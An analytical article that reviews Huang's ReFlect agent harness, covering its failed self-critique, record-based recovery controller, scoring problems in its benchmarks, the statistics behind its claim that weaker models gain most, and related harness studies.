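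Self-critique did not score highest outright on any benchmark with published pilot results. Huang audited 100 reflections by Qwen and found that 90 were formulaic statements that everything was on track, while only eight identified a real problem or led to a change of course. In 120 runs, reflection changed one answer, which was wrong both before and after the change.

Reflection therefore corrected no wrong answers and changed no right answers to wrong ones, but it did harm by using up the available output. A quarter of Llama's runs hit the output limit. In 23% of Llama's runs and 7% of Qwen's, the model repeated the same phrase until it ran out of room, often after generating a question about whether its answer was correct. With self-critique, neither model solved any of its ten AIME problems, while with direct answering Llama solved two and Qwen solved one. These samples are tiny, but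 the formulaic reflections alone would explain why self-critique didn't help.

### A record kept outside the model

Huang concluded that a model should not have to solve a problem and check its work in the same stretch of text. In the "heavyweight" version of ReFlect, the harness keeps a separate record of goals, assumptions, evidence, decisions and conflicts, plus a condensed history and saved checkpoints. After each reasoning step, another call to the model extracts new entries from that step's text. Every assumption has a status (active, validated or retracted) and links to the entries that depend on it.

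The harness uses this record to calculate an uncertainty score between 0 and 1. The score rises with the share of unvalidated assumptions, the number of unresolved conflicts (capped at three), the share of low-confidence evidence, and the share of blocked goals. Huang does not give the weights of these four quantities. With equal weights, a record with 75% of assumptions unvalidated, three unresolved conflicts, 50% low-confidence evidence and 25% of goals blocked would score (0.75 + 1 + 0.50 + 0.25)/4, or 0.625.

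Four operators act on the record.

| Operator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| INSPECT | New conflict, uncertainty above 0.6 or a major decision pending | A model call reads only the record, names the type of failure and rates the run good, caution or critical |
| TRANSFORM | Critical rating | Retract assumptions, resolve contradictions, lower confidence or return to a checkpoint |
| STABILIZE | Too many steps since the last reflection | Condense the history, mark supported assumptions as validated and save a checkpoint |
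| DIVERSIFY | Too many steps without progress | Try three branches for five steps each and keep the most promising |

### Entering and leaving RECOVER

The controller also has five regimes, which determine how the harness presents the record to the model. A run without problems moves from EXPLORE to EXECUTE once it has a plan, and then to VERIFY when at least 75% of its lowest-level goals are complete and none is blocked. If the last inspection found nothing wrong, the run moves to CONSOLIDATE.

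A run enters RECOVER from EXECUTE when the controller detects a critical issue, or from VERIFY when verification fails. It returns to EXECUTE when uncertainty falls below 0.4 and no critical conflict remains. This exit threshold is lower than the 0.6 that triggers an inspection, so a small change in uncertainty shouldn't send the run straight back into recovery.

The rules for what happens inside RECOVER are much looser. The prompt highlights the diagnosis and the failed goals, but the operators keep the same triggers as in every other regime. The main loop runs TRANSFORM before it updates the regime, so the first repair happens before RECOVER begins. RECOVER also has no budget or fallback of its own. If uncertainty never falls below 0.4, the run continues to the overall step limit, and the harness then compiles an answer from whatever is in the record.

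The exit test is also indirect because it checks the record instead of the answer. Retracting a doubtful assumption can lower the uncertainty score even if the model replaces it with another wrong figure.

### How the repair should work

Huang gives the example of an agent that misreads a table in round 5 and assumes that revenue grew 15% in a year. Its analysis in rounds 6 to 10 builds on that figure. Suppose a later document puts the growth at 5% (an invented number). Under the controller's rules, the repair would go as follows:

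1. The record already lists the 15% figure as an active assumption, with links to two pieces of evidence and one decision that depend on it.
2. The harness adds the 5% figure as evidence and records a conflict.
3. The conflict triggers INSPECT, which rates it critical.
4. TRANSFORM retracts the assumption and retracts or flags the three entries that depend on it.
5. The controller enters RECOVER, and the next prompt shows the diagnosis and the goals that the agent must redo.
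6. The agent repeats the analysis with the new figure. Once uncertainty is below 0.4 and no critical conflict remains, it returns to EXECUTE.

A written reflection might prompt the agent to reconsider its revenue figure but leave the conclusions based on it in place. Here the harness changes the material the model works from. But the repair depends on four things in the record: the original figure listed as an assumption, the links to whatever depends on it, the new figure, and the conflict between the two figures. If each were independently correct 80% of the time, all four would be correct only 41% of the time.

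### A recovery state that runs seldom reached

The two models rarely filled in the record. The extraction call found no evidence items on 84% of problems (92% for Llama and 76% for Qwen). INSPECT and TRANSFORM each ran on about 5% of steps, and DIVERSIFY never ran. Almost all runs moved only between EXPLORE and EXECUTE. None reached CONSOLIDATE, and none returned from RECOVER to EXECUTE.

The table gives accuracy on all 300 problems.

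| Version | Llama | Qwen | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 17.8% | 12.2% | 15.0% |
| Reflexion, three attempts | 20.9% | 17.5% | 19.2% |
| Full heavyweight design | 16.7% | 13.3% | 15.0% |
| Operators removed | 20.0% | 13.5% | 16.7% |
| Operators removed, stopping rule and vote added | 20.2% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Python routing for AIME and FinQA | 26.9% | 29.2% | 28.0% |

If the record is almost empty, the controller can detect little. It can't detect a conflict between new evidence and an assumption that was never recorded, and the uncertainty score is unlikely to rise when the record contains no unvalidated assumptions or open conflicts. The controller can therefore hardly distinguish a run with unrecorded mistakes from one with no mistakes.

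The controller thus ties with direct answering mainly because its test for entering recovery almost never fires, so accuracy would barely change however good the repair is. The experiment provides little evidence about whether retracting a bad assumption and everything that depends on it would help.

Still, if a run had ten steps and the 5% were spread evenly, the repair operator TRANSFORM would have acted in about 40% of runs. Huang does not report how long the runs were or what happened after these repairs. Many of the repairs may have happened outside RECOVER, since the rules provide no way to enter it from EXPLORE.

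Other tests by Huang suggest that repair would also have been difficult. They used simpler loops in which a checker either accepted an answer or sent it back for revision. In the eight tests with more than 50 revisions, only 11% to 16% of revisions produced a right answer.

In the same tests, Huang found that checkers accepted at least 76% of wrong answers, but that rate now looks doubtful as a measure of error detection. Even a checker that combined a format test with the answer key accepted 87%, when a checker that can see the right answer should reject nearly every wrong one. Huang counts every answer that scores below full marks as wrong, including partly correct ones, which may have inflated the rate.

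### A change in scoring

Scoring also affects the comparison with direct answering. After Huang rescored FinQA, the same two models' average with direct answers rose from 15.0% to 26.9% in a later table. The pilot had marked 10% of direct FinQA answers correct, while the main experiment marked 78% correct for Llama and 82% for Qwen. FinQA makes up a sixth of the problems, so a 70-point rise there adds almost 12 points to the overall score, which accounts for the increase.

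The original scorer therefore seems to have missed most of the right answers on one benchmark. Huang gives no rescored result for the full heavyweight design, so how it compares with direct answering is uncertain. Python routing's lead over direct answering also shrinks, from 13 points in the original scoring to 2.4 in the later comparison, where Python routing scored 29.3%. A program that prints a bare number is easier to score than a paragraph of reasoning, which may explain much of the original lead.

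### The lightweight version

Huang's main results come from a "lightweight" ReFlect that has no RECOVER regime, operators or lasting record. An ordinary program checks the form of each problem, such as whether it contains a table or a request for code, and sends it to one of seven tools. For math and tables, the model writes three Python programs and the harness takes the most common result. For logic puzzles, a program applies the stated rules and passes unresolved cases to the model. Three of the tools check the output and retry if it fails. Problems that fit no category go to a vote among five answers.

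One AIME problem is to count the different numerators that appear when repeating decimals with four-digit patterns are written in lowest terms, and to give the last three digits of the count. Answering directly, Qwen counted only numerators that share no factor with 9,999, which gave 6,000 and therefore an answer of 0. With the Python tool, two of its three programs tried every case and printed 392, the right answer. The third printed 776 and was outvoted. The model never diagnosed its original mistake, because the harness had given it a different way to calculate.

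The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks other than SWE-bench, each with 50 problems. The last column, calculated from the published scores, also leaves out ALFRED.

| Model | Direct | Lightweight ReFlect | Gain in points | Gain without ALFRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.5% | 48.0% | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.1% | 41.3% | 15.2 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.1% | 56.4% | 29.3 | 24.9 |
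| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 46.5% | 15.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 31.3% | 42.3% | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.2% | 41.8% | 6.6 | −1.1 |

For ALFRED, Huang wrote a 212-line program that checks whether each action in a household plan is possible at that point. Accuracy rose from below 5% to between 34% and 49%. In the pilot, however, Llama's and Qwen's direct answers included at least 92% of the required actions and ordered them correctly on at least 70% of problems. The main experiment used a different measure, and its very low direct scores may partly reflect answers that didn't match the expected format.

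Sonnet's direct score on ProofWriter is also hard to believe. It got 34% of the puzzles right, fewer than GPT-4o mini and about what it would get by guessing among "true", "false" and "unknown". With the lightweight harness it got 96%. The logic program settled only nine of the 50 puzzles, so Sonnet must have solved at least 39 of the other 41 itself. A model that can do that should score well above chance when it answers directly. Its direct score is probably much too low because of the prompt or the way its answers were scored.

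On SWE-bench, the harness scored 82% to 87% and direct answering scored zero, but nobody ran the patches. An answer got full marks if it was formatted as a patch, edited a code file and added Python lines that parsed. A patch that added only a comment would qualify. The direct answers scored zero because they were written in prose, whereas the harness required a patch and retried if the format was wrong.

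Huang leaves SWE-bench out of the five-benchmark average but includes it in the comparison of accuracy and cost. In that comparison, lightweight ReFlect scores 48.8% with the two 70B-class models and costs 36 cents per 100 "correct" answers, while direct answers score 26.9%. About 20 of the 22 extra points come from SWE-bench and ALFRED. Without the tools written for those two benchmarks, the harness scored 28.9%.

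### Why low baselines appear to gain most

Huang reports that weaker models benefit most from the harness. In a line fitted across the six models and all six benchmarks, the gain falls by 1.69 points for each additional point of direct accuracy. But the gain is calculated from direct accuracy, so some downward slope is expected.

Let D be a model's direct score and H its score with the harness. The gain is H − D, and the slope of the gain against D is

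cov(H − D, D) / var(D) = cov(H, D) / var(D) − 1

The first term on the right is the slope of H against D. If the two scores are unrelated, that term is zero and the slope of the gain is −1. For example, suppose three models score 20%, 30% and 40% directly and all score 45% with the harness. Their gains are 25, 15 and 5 points, so the gain falls by one point for each additional point of direct accuracy.

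The slope should therefore be compared with −1 instead of zero. A slope of −1.69 means the score with the harness fell by 0.69 points for each extra point of direct accuracy. Recalculated from the published scores, the correlation between the two is −0.43, and six unrelated pairs of scores would show a correlation at least as strong about 40% of the time. When Huang excluded ALFRED and SWE-bench, the slope was −1.66, with a p-value of 0.036 against a slope of zero. The p-value against a slope of −1 is about 0.29.

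The line also depends heavily on Sonnet. Without it, the six-benchmark slope is −1.30. Sonnet's strangely low direct scores place it among the weaker models, and it had the largest gain of all. Errors in measuring D also make the slope more negative, because an unluckily low direct score makes a model look weak and its gain look large.

Other research doesn't support a general rule that weaker models gain most. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested ten models with a simple and a more elaborate coding harness. The elaborate harness helped stronger models less on bug repair but more on open-ended work with whole repositories. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) describes a study in which Starace predicted smaller effects for better models but found the opposite on the harder GAIA questions.

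Models also have to be able to use the help. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) gave agents written procedures derived from earlier tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points, compared with 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had less room to improve, while Qwen3-32B often failed to open the relevant procedure or stopped following it. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a model reviewed each of its own proposed steps before execution. Compared with a harness written in code, scores were 1 to 4 points higher with the two strongest models and 12 points lower with the weakest, which had replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed.

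### Can stronger models fill in the record?

Huang predicts that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o could fill in the record reliably, but has only used them with the lightweight version. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of ReFlect or a test of its heavyweight design on a stronger model. Three other systems provide indirect evidence.

In *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026), agents kept a list of confirmed facts, ranked hypotheses and open questions while answering questions that required several searches. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the list up to date from instructions alone. On questions that needed four linked facts, it scored 53.1%, compared with 42.0% for ReAct. GLM-5 followed the format on only about 15% of turns and scored 29.9%, below its 37.8% with ReAct. A clearer prompt and a program that rejected badly formatted turns raised GLM-5's compliance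 to about 99% and its accuracy to 48.9%.

Part of the problem Huang describes might therefore have arisen because the harness didn't require a usable record, and not only because the models' ability was limited. But a format check can't verify that an entry is true. Liu's system also never retracts a confirmed fact, so it would have kept the misread revenue figure.

A much smaller model may be able to keep a smaller record. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only a stack of goals, with the current goal on top. The model checks whether that goal still serves the task and whether anything is blocking it. After two consecutive failures, the model has to choose one of four causes for them, and the harness then adds a missing prerequisite, retries or returns to the parent goal. In one task, an agent had to settle a dinner bill through a payment app, but its first request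 failed because it had not logged in. The harness added a login goal to the top of the stack, and the agent completed the payment.

On the harder tasks of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, this raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 8.6% with ReAct to 30.7%, using about twice as many tokens. GPT-4o improved only from 30.2% to 31.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 56.1% to 60.0%. The harness added a prerequisite in 65% to 94% of these episodes. ReFlect's 5% isn't directly comparable because it counts steps, but here the interventions came with higher accuracy. The apps' error messages probably made the record easier to fill in, because they often identified what was missing.

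Both halves of the controller were necessary. When Liu and colleagues removed the diagnosis that follows a failure, GPT-4o's score on the easier AppWorld tasks fell to 39.3%, below the 48.8% it reached with ReAct and no stack.

*Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents BeliefWeaver, a system for tasks in a computer terminal that relies even more on evidence from outside the model. The model proposes possible causes of a failure, and the harness tests each by running a diagnostic command in a temporary copy of the environment. A proposed cause can guide a repair only if the command's result is consistent with it. If the repair doesn't improve the score from the task's tests, the harness restores the earlier files but keeps the evidence.

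With DeepSeek V4 Pro, BeliefWeaver raised the average score on 113 tasks to 53.7%, from 48.6% when the agent continued as usual. A simpler version with checkpoints and rollback but no persistent record of evidence reached 51.5%. The full system made about 33 controller calls per task and the simpler one about eight, so the last 2.2 points required about four times as many calls.
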